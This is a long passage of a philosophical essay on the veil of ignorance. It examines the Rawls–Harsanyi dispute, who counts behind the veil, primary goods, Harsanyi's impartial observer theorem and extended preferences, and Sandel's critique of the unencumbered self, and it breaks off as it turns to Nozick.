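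It may be impossible to know how large each class will be, because that depends on the principle the parties choose and on how later governments apply it. If they choose average utility, for example, society will still need firefighters, doctors and teachers. To predict what it must pay them, a party would need to know how much each person values leisure against income, and how much people's satisfaction depends on what their neighbours have. Weithman suspects that nobody could know this in advance. Even if there were a law that average utilitarianism puts 60 per cent of people in the upper class, he argues, it would hold only under certain cultural, economic and technological conditions, which a thick veil hides from the parties.

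A party who follows maximin looks only at the worst position, so she does not need to know class sizes, but she still needs a list of positions. Suppose one member of society B has an illness that leaves her with 5 units instead of 20. If the positions are people, the worst in B is 5 and the worst in A is 10, so maximin selects A. If the positions are broad classes that a party judges by their averages, B has a single class with an average of 19.85, and maximin selects B. Gustafsson notes that leximin, which refines maximin by using the next-worst outcome to break ties, also depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

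The problem also arises on a larger scale if the parties do not know which society is theirs. Suppose a party might live in a village of 100 people or a city of 900. Her chance of being a villager is one in two if she thinks the two societies are equally likely, but one in ten if she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 people. Both methods follow the rule of counting everyone within a society once, so she cannot use that rule to choose between them.

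### Is "each person counts once" a principle about evidence?

John Maynard Keynes showed in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that the principle of insufficient reason leads to contradictions if the possibilities can be divided up in any way. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the size or population of any country has to guess where a man lives. The principle implies that the man is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. But it also implies that he is as likely to live in the British Isles, which contain both Great Britain and Ireland, as in France. These judgements cannot all be true unless every probability is zero. Gustafsson replies that the principle should apply only to some privileged way of dividing up the possibilities, but concedes that it is unclear what the restriction should be.

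It seems natural to assign probabilities to persons rather than to trades or classes, because a party will turn out to be a particular person. If she knows that there are 100 people and has no information that favours one of them, her situation resembles drawing a name from a hat. This is a reasonable argument about evidence, and it makes Harsanyi's assumption that she is equally likely to be anyone appealing behind a thin veil.

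The designer of the thought experiment has to choose how likely a party is to be each resident. She tells Matthew the trumpeter to imagine that he had an equal chance of being Luke, but no actual lottery among the residents of his building made him Matthew. She could instead have given the parties twice the chance of being the oldest resident as of being anyone else. That would be wrong for the moral reason that the oldest resident's life does not matter twice as much as anyone else's.

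Weithman criticises the philosopher Lara Buchak's use of the equiprobability assumption, which she defends on moral grounds of this sort. Following Harsanyi, she holds that the parties must have equal chances if their choice is to represent the idea that everyone is treated equally. Weithman credits Mongin with an argument that, in effect, equal treatment does not require equal probabilities. Rawls mentions that one can avoid probabilities entirely by imagining each party as a perfect altruist who reasons as if she were certain to occupy every position. In society A she would have 10 units 90 times and 60 units ten times, or 1,500 in all, while in society B she would have 2,000. She therefore ranks the societies just as a party with equal chances would, although she faces no risk. The ranking depends on counting each person once and adding up the results, and the imagined lottery is only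 one way to present it.

Some real decision procedures count people unequally. In a federation whose upper house gives every state the same number of seats, a citizen of a small state has more weight than a citizen of a large one. Supporters of this arrangement think that states are the right units for some decisions, a view that may be wrong but does not rest on a mistake about probability.

All this supports Moehler's argument in *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute* (2018) that Rawls and Harsanyi reached different conclusions about justice because they set out to model different moral ideals. On this view, they were not mainly disagreeing about how to apply decision theory to the original position. Moehler concludes that neither man won, and that the dispute shows which ideals someone must accept to reach each conclusion.

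Impartiality and impersonality are easy to confuse because both exclude favouritism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in another entry that writers sometimes use "impartial" and "impersonal" interchangeably for the moral point of view. Harsanyi's chooser is impersonal in a strong sense, since she adds different people's gains and losses into a single total. A gain of 50 for one owner offsets a loss of 10 for each of five workers. Rawls's parties are impartial because none of them can arrange the terms to suit herself, but each still has only one life to protect, and another person's gain does not compensate her for a loss. If this is the real disagreement, a better theory of probability would not settle it. Decision theory would still be useful, because someone who has chosen an ideal can be wrong about what it implies.

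### Foreigners, descendants and animals

Rawls's parties choose for the members of a single society. Amartya Sen, in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), calls this closed impartiality, because the procedure is impartial only among members of the group making the decision. He objects, among other things, that it neglects outsiders whom the decision affects. Suppose a tariff would raise each of a country's 100 citizens from 20 units to 22, and lower each of 100 foreign farmers from 10 to 5. A party who knows she will be a citizen supports the tariff, but a party who is equally likely to be any of the 200 people opposes it, since it lowers her expectation from 15 to 13.5.

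Sen also worries that members of a closed group may share a prejudice that none of them notices. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who may be a stranger with very different experience. Rawls's thick veil partly meets this worry by hiding local beliefs from the parties, but the designer still knows those beliefs and may share the prejudice when she decides whom to include.

Rawls starts with one society because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that people who live under the same basic institutions owe one another something beyond the human rights and natural duties that hold everywhere, since those institutions affect their aims and prospects so deeply. This is plausible for a pension scheme that citizens pay into together, but less plausible for tariffs or pollution in a shared river, where one country's institutions affect people in another. In *The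 Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls added a second original position for international matters, but its parties represent whole peoples rather than individuals. Someone who thinks that a person in a large country should count as much as a person in a small one will object to representing people this way.

Later generations are members of the same society, but they cannot attend a meeting of contemporaries. In the first edition of his book, Rawls imagined the parties as heads of families who cared about their nearest descendants. The philosopher Jane English and others criticised this, and in the revised edition he relied instead on his separate requirement about saving. Another solution would be to drop the assumption that the parties are contemporaries. If there were nine future generations, each the same size as the present one, a party with an equal chance of being each person would then have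 a nine-in-ten chance of living later, and so a strong reason to favour saving. Giving each generation a separate original position would not work because, as Gustafsson points out, generations overlap and a new one does not begin at any definite moment.

Whether a party must consider that she might be severely disabled depends on what entitles anyone to be represented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls bases equality on two moral powers, the capacity to have a conception of the good and the capacity for a sense of justice. Most physical disabilities leave both intact, so a party deciding whether buildings should have lifts should allow for the chance that she will need a wheelchair. Rawls nevertheless set the hardest cases aside at first and assumed that everyone's needs and capacities were within a normal range. A person with a profound cognitive disability may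 lack one or both powers. Like an infant, she could not reason behind a veil of ignorance, but Rawls's parties can be trustees who act for others, so her inability to choose is no reason to leave her unrepresented. To exclude her, Rawls would have to hold that principles of justice cover only people who can take part in social cooperation, which many people would find harder to accept than any principle the parties might choose.

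Trustees could act for animals too. Rawls thought cruelty to animals was wrong but placed it outside his theory of justice. A utilitarian who counts every creature that can suffer has no obvious reason to exclude animals. Including them would greatly change the decision, because in a country with more chickens than people, a party with an equal chance of being each chicken or person would probably be a chicken. A designer might think a chicken's interests deserve less weight than a person's, but not knowing her species does not help a party decide how much less.

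### People who might never exist

Sen also objects that a group's decision can change who belongs to the group, which is a problem even if foreigners do not matter. Policies on housing, schools or child benefits affect how many children people have, so the parties may have to choose a principle before there is a fixed list of people who will live under it.

Total and average utilitarianism agree when the population is fixed, but not when it can grow. If a society of 100 people with 20 units of welfare each doubles in size, its total goes up as long as the average stays above 10. Rawls observes that, on the total view, the population should therefore keep growing as long as the average falls slowly enough, however low it gets. Because the parties want to advance their own interests and do not care about the total, he expects them to prefer a principle that sets a minimum for average welfare.

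This argument assumes that each party will exist. Suppose society C has 100 people with 20 units of welfare each, and society D has 300 people with 10 each. A party who is certain to be a member of whichever society she chooses expects 20 in C and 10 in D, so she chooses C, which has the higher average. If instead there are 300 possible people, she is equally likely to be any of them, and never existing is worth zero, then she expects 10 in D, where all 300 exist. In C only 100 exist, so she has a one-in-three chance of getting 20 and expects about 6.7. She therefore chooses D, which has the higher total. With *N* possible people, her expectation is the society's total welfare divided by *N*. Since *N* is the same for every option, she always chooses the society with the greatest total.

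Derek Parfit thought that the parties' choice was partial if they assumed they would certainly exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared this to assuming that one will be a man while choosing a principle that disadvantages only women. The comparison is partly convincing, because the parties who reject D know that they will not be among the 200 people who never live. But a woman who suffers under an unfair principle has a complaint, and it is hard to see who has one if those 200 people are never born.

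Assigning zero to never existing is also disputable. Gustafsson notes that someone who is never born may have no level of well-being at all, in which case a party cannot calculate an expectation that includes never existing. Even if never existing has a value, the veil does not determine it, and it need not be zero. If it were equal to a life at 5 units, C and D would both be worth 10 to a party, and at any value above 5 she would choose C.

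Assuming that a party is certain to exist also has awkward results. Suppose that 100 people have lives so bad that each scores −10, and that a policy would add another 100 people who each score −5. The average would rise from −10 to −7.5, so a party who is certain to exist and maximises her expected score supports the policy, even though it only adds people whose lives are worse than nothing. A party who might never exist opposes it, because the total would fall from −1,000 to −1,500.

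Ignorance alone therefore does not determine which positions a party might occupy or how likely each one is. Laplace's reasoner could divide her confidence equally because she had been told there were two urns. The designer of a veil has to decide how many positions there are, and her decision already reflects a view about who matters and what units to count them in. If she leaves out foreign farmers, she cannot defend the tariff to them by saying they would have agreed to it behind the veil, because no party there could have turned out to be a foreign farmer.

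## What do the parties want if they do not know their own aims?

Once the designer of a veil has decided whom the parties might turn out to be, each party has to compare those positions. Behind Rawls's thick veil, she does not know what she likes. For example, when she chooses between a rota for practising music and a ban on instruments, she does not know whether she will care about music, silence or neither. Rawls has her seek goods that would help her whatever she turned out to want. Harsanyi lets her know what everyone wants and has her judge each person's life by that person's own tastes.

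### Mutual disinterest

Rawls uses the term "mutual disinterest" for the parties' unwillingness to make sacrifices for one another. Many readers thought this made the parties selfish. In the first edition of his book, Rawls wrote that the parties "take no interest in each other's interests", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that he dropped the phrase from the revised edition because of this criticism.

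Rawls replied that a person's own interests need not be about herself. A party may turn out to be a nurse, a missionary or a mother of five, whose aims mostly concern other people, and she wants to be able to pursue those aims too. Rawls compares her to a trustee, who may not give part of Luke's money to Matthew out of pity, although Luke himself may be as generous as he likes. Rawls also expects the real citizens of a just society to have a sense of justice and to act on it for its own sake.

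Rawls left benevolence out of the parties' motives because he thought it would prevent them from reaching a definite choice. If each party cared as much about everyone else as about herself, a single impartial spectator could replace the contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if she cared less about others than about herself, it is unclear whether she should care half as much or a fifth as much.

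This fraction can change the result. Suppose the choice is between the rota worth 9 to the trumpeter and 3 to the pianist, and alternating evenings, worth 5 to each. A party follows maximin but adds a fraction of the other musician's score to her own. If the fraction is a fifth, the worst position is worth 6 under alternation and 4.8 under the rota, so she picks alternation. If it is three-quarters, the worst position is worth 8.75 under alternation and 9.75 under the rota, so she picks the rota. If she instead maximises expected utility with an even chance of each role, the fraction does not affect her ranking, because adding the same fraction in both roles multiplies the value of every option by the same amount.

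The economist Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, asked why the parties should not be benevolent or envious, as long as their feelings did not single out named people. He saw that they might then disagree about how benevolent to be. Rawls could reply that he left benevolence out for this reason. That is a fair reason to simplify a model, but then the parties agree partly because Rawls removed something they could have disagreed about. Arrow also noticed that Rawls gave the parties ties of sentiment to their descendants when he needed them to save for the future. If Rawls allows family feeling, it is hard to see why he should exclude loyalty to a nation or tribe.

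Rawls also assumes that the parties do not feel envy. Suppose one arrangement gives everyone an income of 10, and another gives half the people 12 and the other half 20. A party without envy prefers the unequal arrangement whichever half she will be in, while an envious one might accept 10 to stop anyone else from having 20. Rawls knew that real people feel envy, and he considered later in the book whether his principles would provoke too much of it. A party without envy may still care about large gaps because she needs self-respect. If having 12 where others have 20 marks people as inferior, the extra 2 may not be worth the loss of self-respect.

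### Primary goods as a substitute for aims

The parties are rational in a fairly ordinary sense. They choose effective means to their ends, would rather achieve more of their aims than fewer, and care equally about every part of their lives. Each party wants to carry out her plan of life, whatever it turns out to be.

From 1980 Rawls also gave the parties an interest in developing the two moral powers on which he bases equality, a sense of justice and the capacity to form and revise a conception of the good. He came to call these, together with the interest in carrying out one's plan, higher-order interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a party with no moral motives still has a prudential reason to want a sense of justice, because other people avoid someone they cannot trust and she would lose the benefits of cooperation. Her interest in being able to revise her aims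 gives her a reason to want freedom of conscience even if she expects to be born into the majority religion, because she might later stop believing in it.

Primary goods are what the parties need to serve these interests. They include rights, opportunities, income, the legal powers that go with offices and professions, and the social bases of self-respect, such as equal citizenship, which give people confidence that their plans are worth pursuing. A party does not know whether she will want to found a monastery or a shipping firm, but she will need money and legal freedom for either. She therefore prefers more primary goods to fewer.

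Some critics, including Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel, doubted that people could choose principles rationally without knowing their deepest commitments. Rawls's defenders answer that people can still choose the background conditions for pursuing those commitments. Hobbes, for example, thought that almost everyone needs personal security, whatever else they want.

This answer works better for constitutions than for smaller procedures. Luke and Matthew would have the same civil rights and the same income whether they alternated evenings or adopted the trumpeter's rota. So a party who looked only at primary goods would have little reason to prefer either, although the two men care a great deal about the difference. To choose between them, she would need to know more about what people want from their homes.

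### Are primary goods neutral?

Even for a constitution, primary goods may help some people more than others. Thomas Nagel objected in *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that they are less useful to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society. He thought Rawls had built into the original position a liberal, individualistic conception of the good, which holds that the best thing for a person is to follow her own path without interference.

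Suppose one woman wants to travel and start a business, and another wants to live in a village where everyone keeps the Sabbath. More income and more freedom of movement help the traveller. The villager can spend extra income on her own observance, but she cannot buy a village where all the shops close on Saturday. Freedom of movement may make her aim harder to achieve, since her neighbours' children can leave. A party behind the thick veil may turn out to be either woman, but if she measures her prospects in primary goods, she will count the extra income and freedom as gains for both.

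Rawls replied in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975) that primary goods also serve people who are not individualists. Churches and other associations can own property, and freedom of association lets people live communally with others who agree. The villager may buy land with fellow believers and make keeping the Sabbath a condition of joining. Rawls conceded that some ways of life would still fail, especially those that survive only by controlling the state and suppressing their rivals. In *Political Liberalism* he accepted that every society excludes some ways of life, including some that people have reason to regret losing. By then he defended primary goods as what free and equal citizens need, rather than what every rational person wants.

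This is a good answer to the charge that primary goods serve only solitary or greedy people. It also shows that Rawls does not need strict neutrality, because a state that enforced the Sabbath for the villager would have to coerce her neighbours. But it assumes that citizens' freedom to revise their aims matters more than the success of any one way of life. The villager may reject that assumption, and Rawls cannot persuade her by pointing out that the parties want primary goods, because he used the same assumption to decide what they want.

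Arrow raised a related problem about what counts as an aim. He noted that a Catholic might reply to Rawls's argument for religious toleration that Catholicism is true, and that any sensible person behind the veil would know this, just as they would know the laws of economics. Arrow favoured wide toleration, but thought that in this case the original position merely turns a conflict of aims into a disagreement about facts.

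### Measuring lives with one index

Primary goods also let Rawls compare people without measuring their happiness. In Arrow's example, one man is satisfied with water and soy flour, while another is desperate without rare clarets and plovers' eggs. If they have the same income, Rawls counts them as equally well off in that respect. He later defended this by arguing that people are responsible for their aims, including expensive tastes they could have learned to restrain.

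That defence does not work for illness. Arrow described a haemophiliac who needed treatment costing about $4,000 a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. He and a healthy man with the same income are not equally well off in any sense that a party would care about. Rawls could add health to the list of primary goods, but would then have to decide how much income makes up for how much ill health. He later proposed leaving ordinary medical needs to the legislature, once it knew how common various illnesses were and what they cost to treat.

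The same difficulty arises whenever there is more than one good. Suppose the least advantaged would have 10 units of income and 4 units of the powers attached to offices under one constitution, and 8 of each under another. If the two goods count equally, the totals are 14 and 16, so the parties prefer the constitution with more power. If a unit of income counts three times as much as a unit of power, the totals are 34 and 32, so they prefer the one with more income. Arrow thought choosing these weights was in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction. He also pointed out that if Rawls could solve the problem by reducing everything to one good, a utilitarian could do the same.

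Maximin requires less information than utilitarianism. A party who follows it only has to know who is worst off, which is a comparison of levels. A utilitarian also has to compare units, meaning the size of one person's gain with the size of another's loss. Greaves and Lederman (2016) give a simple example in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*: someone who donates $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region believes that the child gains far more than the donor loses. This belief seems obviously true, and Harsanyi tried to explain how a chooser behind a veil could make such comparisons.

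### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi's chooser has extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. An observer with extended preferences can rank eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, against eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes.

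This may sound incoherent, since Makena could not possibly be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman reply that we already need to make sense of similar thoughts. A deluded man called Heimson can believe that he himself is David Hume without believing that Heimson and Hume were the same person. If people can have such beliefs about who they are, they can have such preferences too. They can have them without a veil, because people often prefer what they know to be false, as when a sick woman who knows she will not recover still prefers to be well.

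Harsanyi's result is known as the impartial observer theorem. Let *x* be a policy that affects *n* people. The derivation then needs five assumptions:

1. **Extended preferences.** The observer can rank every combination of a policy *x* and a person *i*, where she would live under *x* as *i*, with *i*'s tastes.
2. **Expected utility.** She ranks gambles over these combinations consistently enough that some function V(*x*, *i*) represents her preferences, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value of V.
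3. **Equal chances.** She treats each policy as a gamble with a 1/*n* chance of being each person, so its value is W(*x*) = (1/*n*) × the sum of V(*x*, *i*) over all the people.
4. **Acceptance.** When she compares prospects in which she would be the same person *i*, she adopts *i*'s own preferences, including *i*'s preferences between gambles. If U_*i* is a utility function that represents those preferences, then V(*x*, *i*) = *a_i* × U_*i*(*x*) + *b_i*, where *a_i* is positive.
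5. **A common scale.** She measures everyone's utility on a scale that makes every *a_i* equal to 1 and every *b_i* equal to 0.

It follows that **W(*x*) = (1/*n*) × the sum of U_*i*(*x*)**. The observer therefore prefers the policy with the highest average utility.

The conclusion is weaker than it looks. Without a common scale, the observer maximises a weighted sum, in which the *a_i* determine how much each person's preferences count. The average represents average welfare only if the utilities measure welfare, and it gives a single ranking for society only if every observer has the same function V.

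### Do choices under risk measure welfare?

Harsanyi took his utilities from the theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They showed that if someone's choices between gambles meet certain conditions, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that she always chooses the gamble with the highest expected utility. Her choices do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

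Suppose policy X gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, while policy Y gives Ann 0 and Bob 1. The policies tie, with an average utility of 0.5 each. If we double every number on Bob's scale, Y's average rises to 1 while X's stays at 0.5, so Y ranks higher. Bob's choices under risk fit both scales equally well, because doubling all his utilities never changes which gamble has the highest expected utility for him.

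Harsanyi can answer that the observer's extended preferences determine the scale. If she is indifferent between an even chance of being Ann or Bob under X and the same chance under Y, she gives Ann's gain and Bob's gain equal weight. If she prefers Y, she gives Bob's gain more weight. The scale comes from her rather than from Ann or Bob, so another observer may have a different one.

Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark raised the deeper objection that utilities derived from choices under risk need not measure welfare, even for one person. Suppose Bob is indifferent between a middling job and an even chance of a bad job or a good one. We can then give the bad, middling and good jobs utilities of 0, 1 and 2. But Bob's choices fit two explanations. The middling job may be halfway between the others in welfare, or the three welfare levels may be 0, 1 and 4, with Bob giving up some expected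 welfare to avoid risk.

The difference matters when we add up the numbers for several people. Suppose Ann is just like Bob. One policy gives them both middling jobs, and another gives one of them a bad job and the other a good one. Total utility is 2 under either policy, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. But if the welfare levels for the bad, middling and good jobs are 0, 1 and 4, the unequal policy produces 4 units of welfare instead of 2, and a utilitarian who cares about total welfare should prefer it. Harsanyi's theorem would then describe how a cautious party chooses, rather than show that she should be a utilitarian.

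A defender of Harsanyi can ask what it means to say that the good job is worth 4 rather than 2 if none of Bob's choices would show the difference. Broome and Greaves have both defended Bernoulli's hypothesis, the view that risky choices measure welfare. The defence is plausible if we have no other way to measure differences in welfare. But people seem to understand the thought that an outcome would be much better for them yet not worth the risk, which is hard to express under Bernoulli's hypothesis.

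Arrow had at first denied that these utilities mattered for welfare, but Vickrey's and Harsanyi's argument changed his view. If a party might be anyone, she judges policies by expected utility, and her utility function already includes her dislike of risk. He therefore thought Rawls was wrong to say that average utilitarianism assumes indifference to risk. For example, if the musicians' figures of 9, 3 and 5 are amounts of welfare, and a party's utility is −1 divided by her welfare, then an even chance of 9 or 3 is as good to her as 4.5 for certain, so she prefers to alternate and get 5. Arrow showed that as her aversion to risk increases without limit, her ranking approaches maximin. In the musicians' case, the value to her of the even chance would fall towards 3.

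This partly reconciles Harsanyi with Rawls, but it creates a problem for utilitarians. If a very cautious party can maximise average utility and still choose almost as Rawls recommends, the goal of maximising average utility does little to determine how much one person's welfare may make up for another's loss.

### Must every observer have the same extended preferences?

Harsanyi thought that all observers would agree if they had enough information. Suppose one person prefers a life of adventure and another a quiet life. Something in their genes or upbringing must have caused the difference. Harsanyi included these causes in the description of each life. Both people would then compare the same two options, each consisting of a way of life, a taste for it and the causes of that taste. He believed that psychological laws would lead them to the same ranking.

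Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what a person has preferences about with what causes her to have them. Suppose someone's preferences between comfort and excitement depend on her age, so that her utility is (age/100) × log(comfort) + (1 − age/100) × log(excitement). With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, her utility is about 3.85 at age 40 and 3.93 at age 60. This does not show that she wants to grow older. If we divide the formula by age/100, it still represents the same preferences at every age, but its value falls from about 9.63 at age 40 to 6.55 at age 60. Age affects how she weighs comfort against excitement, but neither formula shows whether she would rather be young or old.

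Broome makes the same point about whole lives. He prefers being an academic with an academic's values to being a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because he values contributing to knowledge. He knows that he would value it differently if he were a financial adviser. A financial adviser may have the opposite preference, even though she knows all this too. Even if the description of each life includes the causes of her values, those causes still influence how she compares the lives. Mongin also finds that the appeal to causes does not prove that preferences must be uniform.

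Another argument for agreement is that an observer who took on everything about Luke's personality would keep nothing of her own, so how good it would be for her to be Luke is just how good it is for Luke. The answer should therefore be the same for every observer. Broome accepts this but denies that her preferences must match the answer. Her preferring Luke's life to Matthew's can hardly be what makes Luke better off than Matthew. Her preferences might still match the facts about welfare if she were rational and well informed. But Broome doubts that there is always a fact about who is better off, because lives contain different goods and no objective scale ranks every combination of them.

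This disagreement affects the choice of policy. Suppose society P has 60 academics and 40 bankers, while society Q has 40 academics and 60 bankers, and everyone has tastes that suit their job. Two observers, Olga and Neil, rate the two lives differently. Olga gives the academic's life 8 and the banker's life 5, while Neil gives them 5 and 8. Olga's averages are 6.8 for P and 6.2 for Q, while Neil's are 6.2 and 6.8. Olga therefore chooses P and Neil chooses Q, even though neither knows who they will be and both count every person once.

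Olga might also disagree with bankers about their own lives. Greaves and Lederman, who take Olga and Neil from Broome, suggest that she may think so little of a banker's preferences that she would rather be an academic with those preferences than a banker with them. This ranking violates the acceptance assumption in Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi compared that assumption to consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own preferences determine their interests. But Olga can let bankers run their own lives without adopting their preferences when she imagines being in their place.

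If the rankings may differ in this way, comparisons can go round in a circle. Suppose that Olga is an academic and Neil a banker, and that each would be worse off if they swapped jobs. Suppose also that everyone thinks each job is better for the person who does not want it. They would all rather be Olga as a reluctant banker than Neil as an eager one, and rather be Neil as a reluctant academic than Olga as an eager one. If welfare follows both people's preferences about their own lives and everyone's shared extended preferences, then:

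- Olga the academic is better off than Olga the banker.
- Olga the banker is better off than Neil the banker.
- Neil the banker is better off than Neil the academic.
- Neil the academic is better off than Olga the academic.

These statements cannot all be true. Greaves and Lederman consider two stricter standards of rationality that would avoid the circle. The first requires a rational person's preferences to respect every fact about who is better off. But if rational people can still disagree about two lives, neither life can be better than the other, nor can they be equally good. If even one rational person thought education was bad for people, we could not say that an educated life is better than an otherwise identical uneducated one. The second standard requires preferences to match the facts about welfare exactly, so that everyone agrees. But these facts are supposed to depend on people's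 preferences, so neither has an independent basis.

*Extended preferences* (Broome, 1998) concludes that comparisons between people cannot rest on preferences alone. Broome thinks we can make such comparisons, and he takes this as a reason to reject the view that all our knowledge of welfare comes from preferences. Harsanyi's observer could then use a theory of what is good for people, which might include pleasure, health or friendship. The veil would still prevent her from favouring herself, but someone would have to defend that theory to the people who live under her choice.

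Changing how the observer handles probability does not remove the need to compare utilities between people. Mongin offers a version of Harsanyi's theorem that uses subjective probabilities instead of equal chances, but observers with different probabilities may then give people different weights. *The ignorant observer* represents the observer's ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities and arrives at a mixture of Harsanyi's and Rawls's criteria, but it still relies on comparable utilities.

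Observers may not need to agree on every comparison of well-being. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, models comparisons that rank some pairs of lives and leave others unranked. Suppose all reasonable observers think that one unit on Bob's scale is worth between half a unit and two units on Ann's. They will all consider a policy that gives Ann 10 units and takes 1 unit from Bob an improvement, since Bob loses at most 2 units on Ann's scale. If the policy gives Ann only 1 unit, they will disagree. The parties could reject slavery or torture using comparisons like the first, but a choice between two decent constitutions may depend on comparisons like the second.

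Arrow thought that some conflicts of this kind might have no solution acceptable to everyone, because people with different experiences remain partly "inaccessible to each other". He therefore disagreed with Rawls's view that voters should vote for what they think is just, not for their own interests. If voters do not express their interests, he argued, nobody can know whether the ends of justice are being achieved. A party who cannot compare the lives of academics and bankers may still have reason to choose a procedure that lets both groups speak for themselves. But she has to decide how much each vote should count before she knows what they will say.

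## What is lost when the parties have no history or attachments?

Olga and Neil disagreed about two societies because each judged the lives of academics and bankers by their own values. Behind Rawls's thick veil they could not disagree in this way, because neither would know their own values. They also would not know whether they had children or a religion, or what their ancestors had done to each other. Some critics think that a person who knew so little about herself would have no basis for choosing anything. Others object that people have claims because of past events, and that parties who know nothing of their society's history cannot recognise those claims.

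### The unencumbered self

The philosopher Michael Sandel made the best-known version of the first objection in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). He argued that Rawls relies on a picture of the person as an "unencumbered self", for whom there is always "a distinction between the values I have and the person I am" (quoted in the *Mises Review*). A woman who sees herself this way thinks of her religion and her family as things she has and could give up while remaining the same person.

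Sandel thought that most people also have attachments he called constitutive, because they partly make someone who she is. A woman who looks after her elderly father did not choose him as her father. If she tried to work out what she owed him while setting aside that she was his daughter, she would be ignoring the fact she most needed.

Sandel argued that a chooser needs a reason to prefer one option to another, and gets it from her aims. If she can adopt or drop any of her aims, she needs a further reason to keep some and drop others. Someone with no constitutive attachments has no such reason, so she can only consult whatever desires she happens to feel. Sandel thought that she would lack character and choose arbitrarily, though Rawls's admirers might regard her as perfectly free.

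Alasdair MacIntyre reached a view similar to Sandel's in *After Virtue* (1981). He held that people can work out what to do only if they know what stories they are part of. In his view, everyone starts life as somebody's child and as a member of some town, nation or trade, and inherits debts and obligations with these roles. He complained that Rawls treats citizens like shipwrecked strangers who must invent rules for an island where none of them has any history. He also thought that a modern American who denies all responsibility for the effects of slavery because he never owned a slave has misunderstood who he is. Sandel worried mainly that the parties have no basis for choosing, but MacIntyre's example suggests that they would also overlook obligations that nobody chose.

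### Agreement between identical parties

In *Contract Theory and Justification*, a chapter of the same book, Sandel also asks why anyone should think Rawls's principles just because the parties would choose them. The usual answer is that the parties agree to them, but Sandel argues that what matters in the original position is "not what they decide but what they discover". Luke and Matthew can bargain over their rota only because they want different things, and they can usefully discuss it only because each has noticed something the other missed. Behind the thick veil, everyone reasons alike, so the parties would "agree" only in the way that two pupils agree when they get the same answer to a sum.

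Jean Hampton had already questioned whether Rawls had a contract theory at all. In *Contracts and Choices* (1980), she argues that the parties do not make a contractual agreement on the two principles and should not. There is a good case for the second claim as well as the first, because if the parties differed enough to make a real contract, someone like Matthew could again hold out for better terms.

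Sandel and Hampton seem to be right about this, but how much it matters depends on what the agreement was for. A reader who treats the original position as a way of working out her convictions loses little, since an argument can be just as good when only one person makes it. The loss is more serious for anyone who hoped that the principles would get some authority from the parties' will.

Sandel also thought that the parties discover that they already belong to a community. The difference principle lets a gifted surgeon earn more only if this helps the least advantaged, and Rawls defended it partly by saying that nobody deserves her natural talents. Sandel replied that even if the surgeon does not deserve her talents, her fellow citizens do not thereby have a claim on what she earns with them. They would have a claim if they and the surgeon already shared one another's fortunes, as members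 of a family do, but the parties lack such ties. Rawls later explained that he meant that people can all gain from the differences in their talents and should share the gains on terms of reciprocity, not that society owns anyone's talents. This answers Sandel if citizens who cooperate owe one another reciprocity whether or not they feel any attachment, which Rawls assumed and Sandel doubted.

### Trustees and restricted reasons

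Rawls's defenders think Sandel mistook the parties for a theory of what people are like. *Reassessing the Self* (2025) argues that Sandel conflated Rawls's account of actual moral persons with a hypothetical device. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the parties "artificial persons" with a role in a thought experiment. Von Platz says that the veil expresses an ideal of democratic citizenship and implies no view about the metaphysics of the self.

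Rawls compares the parties to trustees. A solicitor who manages a fund for a small child does not know whether the child will become a nun or a racing driver, but she can still keep the money safe and refuse a gift that would oblige the child to marry within a certain faith. Whether she has constitutive attachments herself makes no difference. She needs to know only what almost anyone needs to pursue their aims, and Rawls's list of primary goods is meant to supply that knowledge.

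Real people do not have to become unencumbered selves to enter the original position. Rawls says that anyone can do so "simply by reasoning in accordance with the enumerated restrictions on information". The encyclopedia compares this to a mathematician who ignores facts about herself while she works on a proof. She may be a devout Catholic and remain one throughout, but she does not use her faith as a step in the argument.

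From the 1980s on, Rawls also separated a person's public identity from her moral identity. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus, he may have become a different man in every way that mattered to him, but in a democratic society he would have kept the same rights and property. Rawls accepted that citizens may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from certain loyalties, and denied only that their standing as citizens should depend on those loyalties.

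These replies refute the claim that Rawls needs an impossible kind of person. They give weaker support to the view that people should set aside their attachments when they reason about justice. The mathematician's faith is irrelevant to her proof, but a believer may think her faith is highly relevant to how people should live together. According to the encyclopedia, Rawls's claim that people's conceptions of the good are irrelevant to the choice is more controversial than the same claim about their race or wealth.

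Trustees also have trouble with attachments that are not interests. Suppose a government wants to flood a valley to make a reservoir. A trustee for the villagers might accept more valuable houses and some money for their distress. But one villager believes she owes it to her dead to stay near their graves. A trustee who treats this duty as a strong preference that a better price could satisfy has misunderstood it. The trustee can know in general that people have such ties, so she might insist that the government hear the villagers, or even get their consent, before it floods anything. That would protect attachments as a class, but the trustee still could not give any weight to this villager's duty, so this part of Sandel's argument survives the replies.

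### Who made what?

The villager might add that her grandparents built her house. The parties would not know this either, and Robert Nozick thought that this ignorance biases them against a class of principles.

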